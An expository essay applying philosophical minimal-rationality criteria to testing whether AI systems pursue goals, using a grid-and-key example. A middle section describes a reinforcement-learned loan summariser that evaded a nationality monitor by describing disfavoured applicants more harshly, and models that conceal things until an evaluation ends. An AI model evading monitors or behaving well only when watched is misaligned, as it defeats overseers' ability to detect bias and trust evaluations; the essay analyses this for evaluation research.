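# Minimal rationality criteria as tests for goal-directed reasoning in AI systems

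## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Minimal rationality criteria specify how much correct inference and appropriate action a system must show before an observer may attribute beliefs and goals to it. They come from the philosophy of mind, where Christopher Cherniak proposed that an agent must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions and inferences that its beliefs and desires make appropriate. The standard is deliberately low because people have beliefs even though they forget things, contradict themselves and miss obvious consequences. Researchers can use such criteria to ask whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system reasons toward a goal without asking whether it thinks as people do.

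Suppose a language model controls a figure on a grid of squares. Each turn, a program describes the grid in text, the model answers with a move, and the program carries it out. A wall with a locked door divides the grid. A key lies in a far corner, and a marked square lies beyond the door. The figure walks to the corner, picks up the key, comes back, opens the door and stops on the marked square.

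The system's behavior could be explained in three ways. On the goal explanation, the system wanted to reach the marked square, believed that the door was locked and that the key would open it, and worked out its moves from there. On the rule explanation, training has left the system with a fixed habit of going to the key, then to the door, then to the square, and the habit doesn't depend on what the key is for. On the text explanation, the system is continuing a familiar kind of writing. Its training text contains many puzzle walkthroughs and transcripts of adventure games. A player who finds a key in such a transcript usually goes on to open a door with it, and the model's moves are simply what would come next.

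All of these explanations fit the run equally well. To distinguish them, suppose someone removes the door, leaving an open gap in the wall and making the key useless. If the goal explanation is right, the figure should ignore the key and walk through the gap, but if the rule explanation is right, it will still detour to the corner. The text explanation makes a less definite prediction. The model will probably fetch the key, because puzzles seldom mention a key that nobody needs, and its output may even describe opening the missing door. But much will depend on wording, and the response may differ when the same gap is described in the vocabulary of a well-known game rather than in unusual vocabulary.

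These forecasts are weaker than they look. A slightly better rule, "if there is a locked door, fetch the key first", also sends the figure through the gap. And a system with a good goal may still pick up the key because it failed to detect the gap, the detour carries no penalty, or it predicts another door further on. One changed layout therefore shifts the odds among the explanations but does not establish which is correct.

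### The terms

A *belief* is a state in which a system takes the world to be a certain way, for instance that the door is locked. A *desire* is a state that inclines a system to bring something about. A *goal* is the outcome around which behaviour is organised, here the figure standing on the marked square. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), reports Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system can pursue a goal without having desires. For Butlin, desires also require that the system use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning, whereas most present systems get their goals from a designer.

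An *inference* is a step from some beliefs to a further belief or a decision that they support. For example, someone who believes that a door is locked and that a certain key opens it may decide to fetch the key. Philosophers disagree about what else an inference requires. Millière and Buckner cite Paul Boghossian for a demanding view, on which the reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion. Less demanding accounts, which allow for inference in animals, require only that the step be guided by some general procedure sensitive to the structure of the problem. A purely behavioural test can hardly target more than this less demanding kind of inference.

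*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines intentional agency as the capacity to act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Computer scientists often use *agent* more loosely, for anything that receives information from its environment and acts on it. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Anything that acts has a policy, including a system that chooses every move by reasoning, so learning that the figure on the grid "is only following a policy" doesn't settle whether it is reasoning toward a goal.

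A *large language model* is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A *language-model agent* is such a model inside a program that lets it observe, remember, plan and act. A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that many recent models write out before they answer. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by giving its actions numerical scores, called rewards, and making high-scoring actions more likely. A reward for reaching the marked square might produce a system that wants to reach it, or one that only has a habit of going there.

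Neither a model's chain of thought nor its training objective is enough to establish whether the goal explanation or the text explanation is correct. A model that writes "the door is locked, so I need the key" before it moves may not have reasoned that way. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the logical validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct, and in which models sometimes did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. They also reject the inference that a model only predicts text because it was trained to predict text, which they call the redescription fallacy. This inference confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does, and it ignores later training, which optimises for things other than predicting the next token. The text explanation may be true of the figure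 on the grid, but it needs evidence.

### What "genuine" may mean

People who ask whether the system *genuinely* reasons toward the square can mean different things. In the predictive sense, it does so if attributing the goal to it is the best way to predict what it does. In the counterfactual sense, it does so if its behaviour would change in the right way when the goal or the facts changed. In the causal sense, it does so if something inside it represents the goal and causes the behaviour. Each sense has a philosophical tradition behind it, and much disagreement about AI systems comes from people using different senses.

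The predictive sense belongs with *interpretationism*, whose best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett writes that a system whose behaviour we predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *AI Wellbeing*). Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state the view as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

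On the interpretationist account in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026), a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views about the world that would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. On the grid, the detour to the corner promotes reaching the square only if the key opens the door, so an interpreter who attributes the desire to reach the square must also attribute the belief that the key opens the door. Because interpreters attribute beliefs and desires together, they can nearly always keep attributing the desire they favour by adjusting the beliefs, so a single run does little to show which desires the system has.

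An obvious objection is that this account attributes beliefs too easily. A thermometer's behaviour fits the claim that it "believes" it is warm. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, interpretationists such as Dennett reply that the attribution counts only where it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. In the grid example, the goal must therefore explain the run better than the rule does, not merely fit it. The standard is still low. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism is compatible with very simple creatures having beliefs and desires, and that it requires neither consciousness nor intelligence. List, who adopts much of Dennett's method, expects many people to object that it makes agency depend on the observer.

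*Dispositionalism*, which goes with the counterfactual sense, holds that a belief or desire is a set of tendencies to behave in certain ways across actual and possible circumstances. Robert Stalnaker's version, which both Goldstein and Levinstein and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use, defines each state in terms of the other. A system desires an outcome when it tends to act in ways that would produce that outcome if its beliefs were true. It believes something when it tends to act in ways that would get it what it desires if that belief and its other beliefs were true. The condition that the beliefs are true matters when scoring a test. If the program falsely reports that an open door is locked, a system that wants to reach the square should fetch the key, because that is the right response to what it has reason to believe, even though the trip is wasted.

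The line between dispositionalism and interpretationism is thin. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Stalnaker's passage in setting out interpretationism, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote it as a statement of dispositionalism. Neither view requires any particular internal structure. The practical difference is one of emphasis, and it shows in what a tester does: the dispositionalist cannot stop at runs that happened to occur, but has to change the situation and look. (Some dispositionalists ask for more. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief, so that a system with only the behavioural and cognitive ones would be a borderline believer at best. No test of behaviour can address that requirement.)

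A simulated town built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues shows the limits of observation without intervention. Each resident was a language-model agent with a written backstory and a running record of its experiences, which the model used to plan the next day. One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them all, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little would unify these conversations without the goal. They conclude that language-model agents have beliefs and desires on every viable interpretationist theory and on every viable dispositionalist theory that leaves out conscious experience. Their argument is fair as a point about prediction. But the goal was in the text the model was continuing, and a model that was merely continuing a story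 about a keen party planner would also send invitations. To tell whether the agent was pursuing the goal or only continuing the story, we would want to know what it does when the residents say they have already held the party, or when the hall burns down.

*Representationalism*, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, fits the causal sense. It holds that to believe something, a system must have an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from the leading theories of what makes an internal state a representation, and argue that language models meet all five. The state should carry information about the world and affect what the system does. Reasoning with it should follow patterns familiar from everyday psychology. Its structure should mirror the structure of what it represents, and it should have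 arisen through a process of selection, which may include training.

Their running example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, small models that read a piece of information from another model's internal activity, to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes erred only 1.7% of the time. This result bears on the condition about information, but a state can carry information that nothing downstream uses. The researchers therefore also altered the internal record of a square, and the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. Even this does not amount to a goal, because representing the current board is different from representing how the game is to end up. Millière and Buckner point out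 that later work found a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single coherent method, and that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves in search of a win.

Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment is the standard reason for using the causal sense even when behaviour already changes in all the right ways. Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges. A similar table for the grid, with a stored move for every layout and every history, would send the figure through the gap when the door is gone and back to the corner when the door returns. It would pass any behavioural test without working anything out. Real language models are not such tables, since, as Millière and Buckner note, they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only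 so much. Block's example shows a limit in principle on what behaviour can prove. In practice, the more immediate worry is that a model has memorised enough cases and rules of thumb to cover the layouts a tester happens to try.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much more cautious about beliefs and desires than about representations. They allow that coding agents split a task into parts, write and test code and revise their plans when something fails, and that this is hard to describe without goal language. But they also point out that the user supplies the goal, that such agents commonly start each session with no memory of the last, and that their behaviour may come from a patchwork of training stages and instructions with no unified set of goals behind it. They take instability most seriously, because a slight change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour, and anything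 that disappears when a request is reworded is a poor candidate for a goal.

They sketch two replies. The first is that each session may be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the instance that plays chess today need not agree with the one that wrote poetry yesterday. Chalmers makes a related proposal in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he suggests that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He describes this entity as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether it has real beliefs and desires. The second reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the varying outputs, and that the apparent instability may be a gap between what the model believes and what it says. The first reply is easier to test because it still predicts consistent behaviour within a session. The second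 is harder to test because "it wants to please the user" can fit almost any output unless somebody specifies beforehand which outputs would count against it.

### Why the answer matters

Safety evaluators already need an answer, because their findings often depend on one. A finding that a model hid something *in order to* pass a test attributes to the model both a goal and a belief about the tester. An incident report that gives a system's motive also attributes a goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, argues that such attributions are difficult at best and that, for current language models, there may be no fact that settles them. The paper separates deception by conditioned response from deception carried out because of its effect on someone else's mind. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to any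 user named Alice is probably showing a conditioned response. Role-play adds a further difficulty, because a model in a fictional scenario may write a deceiver's lines without intending to mislead anyone.

One of Smith and colleagues' cases has the same structure as the key and the door. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to summarise loan applications, on data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model began describing applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to conceal the information, or it may have learned a reflex to use harsher adjectives. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could settle the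 question. They recommend putting the model into closely related scenarios, trying to change what it believes, and measuring how its actions respond.

The two diagnoses call for different remedies. Developers can often measure a reflex and train it away by ordinary means. A system that conceals things on purpose and knows it is being evaluated may behave well only until the evaluation ends.

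## How much rationality an agent must have: Cherniak's minimal conditions

Before crediting a system with a goal and a belief about the tester, an evaluator needs to know how rational the system must be to have them. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asked this about agents in general and began with an everyday kind of prediction. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. Watson throws a smoke bomb into the room and shouts "fire", and the opponent runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place. This is easy to predict once we know that the opponent wants to keep the photograph and believes that fire would destroy it. A pedestrian stepping onto a crossing predicts what the driver will do in the same way. Any standard of rationality for believers must allow such predictions.

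### The argument by elimination

On the *assent theory* of belief, an agent believes exactly the statements it would affirm, so belief requires no rationality at all. (Bertrand Russell held an inward version, on which believing a proposition means having it come to mind with a feeling of assent.) On this theory, Holmes's opponent could believe that the photograph is about to burn, want above all to save it, and stay seated. An agent need not make any inference from its beliefs, however obvious or useful, and any number of its beliefs may contradict one another. The theory predicts almost nothing except what the agent will say when asked. This matters for language models, which readily answer questions about what they believe. If the model on the grid affirms that the door is locked, the assent theory counts that as a belief even if the figure then keeps walking into the door.

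A theory could also require perfect rationality. Cherniak calls an action *apparently appropriate* when, according to the agent's own beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. An ideally rational agent undertakes every such action. This requires unlimited logical ability, because an agent can't recognise every appropriate action unless it can work out every useful consequence of its beliefs. If someone's life depended on whether Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) follows from the accepted axioms of number theory, an ideal agent would work it out. Mathematicians have tried for centuries and failed, and nobody concludes that they do not really believe the axioms. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of belief is even more demanding, because its agents believe *all* the consequences of their beliefs, including the useless ones.

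More computing power would not remove the difficulty. Cherniak says that even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would fall short. The work of checking beliefs for consistency grows quickly with the number of beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports a calculation from Cherniak's 1986 book that an ultra-fast computer would take 20 billion years to check just 140 logically independent beliefs. The entry describes the 1.4 × 10⁴² items to check as pairs of beliefs, but this must be a slip, since 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of possible combinations of true and false for 140 statements.

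Cherniak rejects the comparison that defenders of the ideal standard draw with the ideal gas laws, which are useful although no gas obeys them exactly. Real gases come close to the ideal, but a person has no better than a chance probability of finding the best action when finding it is as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture. He thinks phlogiston theory, the abandoned account of burning, is a fairer comparison for many situations. He also argues that a finite creature would be irrational even to try to meet the ideal standard, because it would be perfecting its beliefs when it should be looking for food. He calls it "a sulk because of human finitude" to insist on the standard anyway and so give up predicting people from their beliefs.

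The only remaining option is that believers must be rational to some degree short of perfection. The argument is sound within its limits, but it only places the standard somewhere in the wide range between no rationality and perfect rationality. It also depends on the premise that we could predict nothing from belief attributions if belief required no rationality. Some philosophers deny this, and the next section considers their view.

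### What the conditions require

Cherniak derives the conditions below from the general condition that an agent would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that are apparently appropriate. He offers all of them as necessary for having beliefs and leaves open whether they are sufficient. A system that fails them badly enough lacks the beliefs in question, but meeting them does not establish that a system has those beliefs.

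The general condition alone is far too easy to meet. Suppose the figure on the grid moves at random, and from most squares two of the four directions bring it nearer to the key. The chance that at least one of 20 moves goes the right way is 1 − (1/2)²⁰, or more than 99.9999%. So the random figure attempts "some" of the actions appropriate to wanting the key and, by the same arithmetic, some of those appropriate to avoiding it. Cherniak therefore adds a requirement of *negative rationality*, that the agent not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. The random figure fails this requirement, since about ten of its 20 moves take it away from the key. Cherniak sets no number for "too many", but he notes that the general condition concerns what the agent *would* do, so it covers circumstances that never arise as well as what happened.

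An agent that can't draw conclusions can't choose appropriate actions either, so the general condition implies a condition on inference. The agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that are apparently appropriate. Cherniak's example is an agent that believes "if it rains, then the dam will break" and "it is raining". The agent also believes that it is standing below the dam and would drown if the dam broke, and it does not want to die. It follows from the first two beliefs, by *modus ponens*, that the dam will break, which gives the agent a reason to leave. An agent that never drew such conclusions might still run uphill on a whim, but it could not run *because* of what it believed about the rain and the dam. If it were like this in general, we could not predict what it would do by crediting it with beliefs, and Cherniak denies that it would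 have any.

The agent in this example can fail to pick out "will the dam break?" as a question worth answering, or it can fail to answer it. Cherniak illustrates the first failure with a reasoner that starts from a belief p and deduces only "p and p", then "p and p and p", and so on. Every step is sound, but the reasoner drowns because it never considers the dam. Cherniak therefore requires a believer to undertake some of the useful inferences and to succeed at some of those it undertakes. He warns that these need not be two separate mental processes, since choosing a good question often takes deduction, and a long deduction often depends on choosing good intermediate steps. Still, a tester can ask the system directly whether the dam will break. A correct answer from a system that otherwise stays put suggests that it failed to select the question or to act on the answer.

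The agent doesn't have to put any of this into words. If beliefs and desires cause an appropriate action in the right way, Cherniak treats the agent as having concluded that the action is desirable, and on this view a young child can make inferences without language. Nor does the agent have to reason about which inferences to make. If it did, it would have to reason about that reasoning too, and would never begin. Most of these choices must come from learned habits or natural selection. That complicates the contrast between rule and goal on the grid. A trained habit of considering keys whenever a door appears is no evidence against reasoning, because every finite reasoner depends on such habits. The rule explanation requires a habit that takes the figure to the corner regardless of what it has reason to believe about the key.

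The agent must also meet a minimal consistency condition, which requires it to eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs. These include open contradictions, such as p together with not-p, and hidden ones, such as p, "if p then q" and not-q. Suppose the agent below the dam held all the beliefs above and also believed that the dam would hold. It might then act on that belief or on the ones that conflict with it. If its beliefs could contain any number of such inconsistencies, an observer could never expect it to act on any given belief, and attributing beliefs to it would again yield no predictions.

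Davidson thought agents needed much more rationality than this. In Cherniak's reading, he assumed that a believer's preferences could never be circular, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. Cherniak thinks this is plainly false of people, because inconsistent preferences often best explain what they say and do. (A later section covers how researchers measure the consistency of preferences.) A related objection is that an agent with clashing beliefs has no single view of the world that we could ascribe to it. This objection has some force when an agent's beliefs clash everywhere, but much less when someone has forgotten an appointment.

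### Which inferences count, and how much

An agent must make some inferences to count as a believer, but no particular one is compulsory, with the possible exception of a few very obvious ones. Philosophers say that a concept of this kind has a *cluster* structure. The abstract of Cherniak's *Feasible Inferences* (1981) drops the exception and says that an agent can be unable to make any particular inference, as long as it can make some. So a tester should be wary of a test with a single decisive item. An agent meets the conditions through an accumulation of inferences, and Cherniak says that we generally apply the conditions as probabilities. The resulting vagueness doesn't trouble him. Someone who sees a guest about to sit on an antique chair should say that it is fragile, because the guest would break it before anyone could measure its fragility precisely.

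Within the cluster, failing to make an easy inference counts more heavily against the attribution than failing to make a hard one. Cherniak calls an account of which inferences an agent can be expected to make a *theory of feasible inferences*. In everyday life we all have a rough one for human beings. We expect people to pass easily from "if it rains, the match is off" to "if the match is on, it isn't raining". We expect them to have more trouble with his other example, which is also valid and in words might run from "there is someone such that, if she comes, everybody will dance" to "if everybody comes, everybody will dance".

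How hard an inference is depends on memory as well as on logic. In Cherniak's example, a person who is thinking at one moment both that his trumpet practice angers the landlord and that he is practising now should see that he is angering the landlord. The same inference is much harder for someone who holds both beliefs but has not put them together. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) explains this with a standard psychological model that divides memory into a small working store, which holds about six items at a time, and a vast long-term store that is nearly inert. Beliefs can serve as premises only while they are in the working store. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that he is holding a lit match, yet he uses the match to look into a petrol tank. Because he needed light, he looked up the match in memory under "means of illumination", and the belief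 about petrol stayed filed under "means of ignition". We do not say that Smith lacked either belief. The same applies to Jones, who proves early in a long derivation that a = b and later that b = c, but then can't work out whether a = c.

For this reason Cherniak in effect has two inference conditions, a strict one for beliefs the agent is considering and a lenient one for those in storage. He draws the scheme as nested sets. The outermost set contains all inferences from the agent's beliefs, sound or not. The next contains the sound inferences, which a believer would have to make on Hintikka's standard. The third contains the sound inferences that are apparently useful, which the ideal agent makes, and the fourth contains those that are also feasible for this particular agent. The fifth contains the inferences the agent must make to have beliefs, and more of these come from beliefs under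 consideration than from beliefs in storage. The innermost set is the empty set, which is all the assent theory requires.

An agent *ought* to make all the sound inferences that are both feasible for it and apparently useful, and Cherniak calls an agent that does so pragmatically rational. To have beliefs, it *needs* to make only some of them. A mathematician may have proved "if p then q" last week and p this morning, need q to finish a proof, and still not have noticed that she has it. She ought to infer q and can fairly be criticized for not doing so, but this is no reason to deny that she believes p. A score based only on correct answers does not separate the two requirements, because a system can reason poorly and still have the beliefs in question.

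### Who sets the pass mark

Dennett had objected to the idea of a minimum. He argued that perfection is at least not an arbitrary standard, and asked what could guide the choice of a lower one, whether for a given person, for human beings or for ten-year-old girls. He also held that our grounds for ascribing any beliefs to an agent weaken as we uncover irrationality.

Cherniak replies that how much rationality an agent must have depends on that agent's psychology. If a person makes enough of the easier inferences, failing to draw a conclusion that would take a human longer than the universe will last does not count against his having beliefs. His finite resources also explain the failure simply. So an agent above the threshold is no less intelligible for falling short of ideal rationality.

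A theory of the subject's abilities answers part of the objection well, because it lets us decide which failures to excuse and how to weigh the rest. It does not settle how many unexcused failures are too many, and Cherniak claims only that it reduces the vagueness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a sharper complaint from Kwame Anthony Appiah, who doubted that the conditions are rich enough to characterise an agent. The entry illustrates his worry with a reasoner who removes a few inconsistencies, but only on Tuesdays. This reasoner technically meets the consistency condition, yet something is obviously wrong with it. The theory of feasible inferences helps here, because an inconsistency that the reasoner can remove on Tuesday is presumably no harder to remove on Wednesday, so its failures on Wednesday have no excuse. However, we would find those failures only by testing the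 reasoner on days other than Tuesday.

The entry also notes that Cherniak's background theories describe a typical human, and that nobody is exactly typical. If a conclusion is obvious to Alice but not to most people, Cherniak's reply to Dennett suggests measuring Alice's own abilities to decide whether she must draw it. Taken too far, this approach could excuse any failure, since one could always say that the inference was infeasible for the subject on that occasion. A tester therefore needs evidence of the subject's abilities that is independent of the behaviour in dispute.

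### Measuring difficulty on the system itself

According to *Feasible Inferences*, very little of the ordering of inferences by difficulty for a typical human can be shown to hold for all agents without examining them. Cherniak says the same about the memory model, and remarks that agents that don't fit it are easy to imagine. A language model is such an agent. One might compare the text it is processing to the beliefs a person is considering, and whatever it retained from training to beliefs in storage. But that text can run to many pages, while the human working store holds about six items, and nothing guarantees that the model uses all parts of the text equally well. A tester who applies the human ordering to a language model will therefore excuse some failures on inferences that are easy for the model and penalize some on inferences that are hard for it.

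So the tester has to measure the ordering on the system. A simple way is to supply the premises and ask for the conclusion many times, placing the premises sometimes side by side and sometimes far apart. Because the tester supplies the premises, there is no need to assume that the system already believes them.

Some invented figures show how much the distance between the two statements affects the evidence. Suppose that a model controls a villager in a text version of the dam story. When the two statements appear together, it concludes in 98% of trials that the dam will break. When several pages separate them, it does so in 60%. Assume that the villager leaves if the model draws the conclusion and stays if it doesn't, and that a system without the two beliefs would leave for unrelated reasons in 10% of trials. If the statements were together, the probability that the villager stays is 0.02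 with the beliefs and 0.90 without them, so staying favours the absence of the beliefs by 45 to 1. If the statements were pages apart, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.90, and staying favours their absence by only 2.25 to 1. A tester who assumed that the distance made no difference would overstate the evidence twentyfold. It would take about five independent failures with the statements pages apart to match one failure with them together.

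The calculation treats a missed inference as the only reason for staying. A system might also stay because it draws the conclusion but has no goal concerning the villager, or because it can't carry out an escape. A later section covers how to distinguish a system that isn't pursuing a goal from one that is unable to achieve it.

### Hoek: beliefs as answers to questions

Cherniak models beliefs as sentences and inference as adding a sentence to the set. Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2024), argues that any account built on sentences leaves the boundary of minimal rationality vague or arbitrary. Everybody agrees that someone who believes "tigers and zebras are striped" believes that tigers are striped, but the sentence view doesn't settle whether someone who believes "p or q" automatically believes "q or p". It also can't easily explain why "it is evening" follows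 so directly from "it is 8:30 pm", since the two sentences share no grammatical pattern. And if we count every easy step as automatic, the agent can reach any theorem through a long chain of easy steps, so we are back to the ideal standard of rationality.

His solution is to treat each belief as an answer to a particular question. A question Q divides the ways the world might be into cells, one for each complete answer. "What date is it?" has a cell for every day of the year. A belief is a pair of a question Q and the set A of its cells that the believer has not ruled out. Q contains another question R if every cell of R is a union of cells of Q, so that a complete answer to Q also settles R. For example, "What date is it?" contains "What month is it?" One belief is *part* of another if the other's question contains its question and the other's answer entails its answer.

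Given these definitions, Hoek can say that the consequences an agent must already believe are exactly the parts of what it believes. Someone who believes that it is 13 March believes that it is March. King William III believed that England could avoid war with France, which entails that England could avoid *nuclear* war with France. He did not believe the latter, because it answers a question that nobody in his time could ask. Parts of parts are themselves parts, so a chain of automatic steps never adds a belief that was not already required, and the requirement does not grow into the ideal standard.

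Hoek treats inconsistency the same way. Two beliefs are *blatantly* inconsistent if they contradict each other on a question that both answer, and a minimally rational agent never has such a pair. "Jack and Jill are over twenty-one" and "Jill and Jane are under eighteen" contradict each other on Jill's age, which both address. But someone may believe that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob and that Cob is taller than Hob. Any two of these beliefs have one person in common, but they don't disagree about that person's height. Only all three together are contradictory, and Hoek allows a rational agent to miss the contradiction.

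Hoek's account is much stricter than Cherniak's about the dam. Hoek proves that if an agent believes p, and believes "either not p, or q", it believes q. If we read "if it rains, the dam will break" as "either it does not rain, or the dam will break", then an agent that believes this and believes it will rain already believes that the dam will break. An agent that does not believe the dam will break must lack one of the other two beliefs. Cherniak allows an agent to hold both without putting them together, as with Smith and his match. His tolerance seems closer to how we treat forgetful people, and it suits a system whose performance falls when its premises are far apart. The advantage of Hoek's strictness is that a single result can refute an attribution of belief, but only if the tester knows which question the system's belief answers, and the system's behaviour does not show that directly.

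His account also explains why some sound inferences are hard. The agent may lack the concepts to pose the necessary question, as William did. The question may require the agent to hold too many distinctions together, as when a visitor who knows several separate routes through a city can't combine them into a shortcut. Or the agent may be able to handle the question but not think of it. For the last case, Hoek takes an example from the psychologists Toplak and Stanovich. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married one? The answer is yes, which one can see by asking whether Kate is married. If she is, Jack is an unmarried person looking at a married one, and if she isn't, she is an unmarried person looking at George. In Toplak and Stanovich's survey, 86% of subjects said that the information did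 not settle the answer.

So a tester can find out whether the difficulty lay in asking or in answering by prompting a system with only the missing question. The 86% figure describes only those subjects. A model that saw the puzzle in its training text may solve it easily but still fail to ask the equivalent question about a door and a key. Testers can use Hoek's account to decide where to look for difficulty, but he leaves open how to measure the difficulty of a question.

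### Ganapini: what happens when the agent notices

The conditions so far concern how many inferences an agent makes and how many inconsistencies it tolerates. Ganapini (2020), in *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, considers how a belief responds to conflict. On the view she calls Traditionalism, an attitude counts as a belief only if it behaves largely rationally, responding to evidence and connecting with other beliefs through inference. She requires only that a belief respond to *perceived* irrationality by restoring coherence, or at least by clearly attempting to. People can hold a belief against the evidence for years and still count as believing it, provided they try to resolve any conflict they notice, even if they do it badly.

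Ganapini's later chapter, *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs*, uses this minimum to separate belief from imagination. Someone who imagines a dragon in the garden need not reconcile it with the neighbours' calm. This bears on the difficulty with role-play from the previous section, because a model writing a character's lines need not make them consistent with what it otherwise treats as true.

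One obvious test is to point out a conflict between a system's beliefs and see how it responds. However, a language model may back down merely because a user has objected, and its new wording may not affect what it does next. To check for the first problem, the tester can sometimes claim a conflict where there is none and see whether the system gives way just as readily. To check for the second, the tester can wait for a later choice that depends on the belief and score that choice instead of the system's reply.

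### The conditions as predictions

The table below applies each condition to the figure on the grid. In every row the hypothesis is that the system wants the figure to reach the marked square and believes that the door is locked and that the key opens it. No single row is decisive, except that a clear failure in Hoek's row would be decisive on his stricter account.

| Condition | Prediction if the hypothesis is true | Result that counts against it |
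|---|---|---|
| General rationality | Across many layouts, the figure makes some of the moves that would get it to the square if the system's beliefs were true | Such moves are no more common than they would be without the goal |
| Negative rationality | Moves that those beliefs make pointless or harmful are rare | The figure wanders off about as often as a random mover would |
| Choosing useful inferences | When two clues together give the key's location, the system works it out if the door is locked and has no need to if the door is open | The system works out irrelevant facts and ignores the clues |
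| Succeeding at some inferences | The figure goes to the place that the clues imply more often than to other places | The figure searches as if there were no clues |
| Consistency | After a report that somebody has unlocked the door, the figure usually stops going for the key | The system accepts the report and the figure keeps fetching the key, at no less cost than before |
| Feasibility | Failures are concentrated on the inferences that this system found hard in separate trials | Failures are as common on inferences that it found easy |
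| Beliefs under consideration | The system combines the clues at least as often when they stand together as when they are far apart | The system fails to combine clues that stand side by side, although separate trials show that it can |
| Parts of beliefs (Hoek) | If the system takes the key to be in the north-east corner, it also takes it to be in the northern half | The system acts on the corner and, in the same run, acts as if the key were in the southern half |
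| Response to perceived conflict (Ganapini) | When the tester points out a real clash, the system revises something and its later moves fit the revision | Only the wording changes, or the system gives way equally to false claims of a clash |

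## What passing or failing such a test can show

A clear failure on these predictions shows that a system lacks beliefs and goals only if minimal rationality is necessary for having them, and a pass shows that it has them only if such rationality is sufficient. Cherniak claims only that it is necessary, which some philosophers deny. Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table, suggests that passing a test of behaviour could never be sufficient.

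### Whether belief requires rationality

In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels argue against what they call the Rationality Constraint, the claim that our concept of belief guarantees that anyone who has beliefs meets some minimal standard of rationality. They list Cherniak among its defenders, but their main target is David Lewis. Lewis held that "belief" gets its meaning from everyday psychology, the loose theory we all use to predict one another, much as "gluon" gets its meaning from particle physics. Nothing counts as a gluon unless it plays the role gluons have in that theory. Everyday psychology includes the assumption that people are modestly rational, so on Lewis's view a believer must be at least somewhat rational.

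Smithies and colleagues concede that actual human irrationality doesn't refute Lewis. People make systematic mistakes in logic and probability, but every current theory of those mistakes allows that people reason well under many conditions. Delusions are harder to reconcile with Lewis's view, but they don't refute it either. A person with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced a spouse or relative, and some patients are upset by or hostile to the supposed impostor. A patient with Cotard delusion, the belief that one is dead, visited South Africa and concluded from the heat that it must be hell. The patient was still drawing an inference, however bizarre, and a low enough standard of rationality can accommodate it.

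Smithies and colleagues argue by small steps from real cases to imaginary ones. Many Capgras patients show no concern for the missing spouse and live contentedly with the "impostor", so little remains of the belief except their sincere insistence on it. The next case is a patient who feels just as certain, but whose certainty rests on no evidence and has no sensible effect on what he infers, does or says. In the cases that follow, all his convictions are like this, then so are those of every member of his species, and finally the species has only one member, a solitary Martian. Smithies and colleagues hold that the Martian still has beliefs, because he feels convinced that things are so, and that any cut-off along the way would be arbitrary.

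Lewis accepted that one "madman" could have beliefs that play no sensible role in his life, but not that a solitary Martian could. On his later view, a person's state can still be a belief in such a case if states of that kind normally play the role of belief in that person's species. Smithies and colleagues object that what somebody believes would then depend on what goes on in other people. Lewis admitted this was counterintuitive, but he saw no better option for a theory that defines mental states by their causes and effects.

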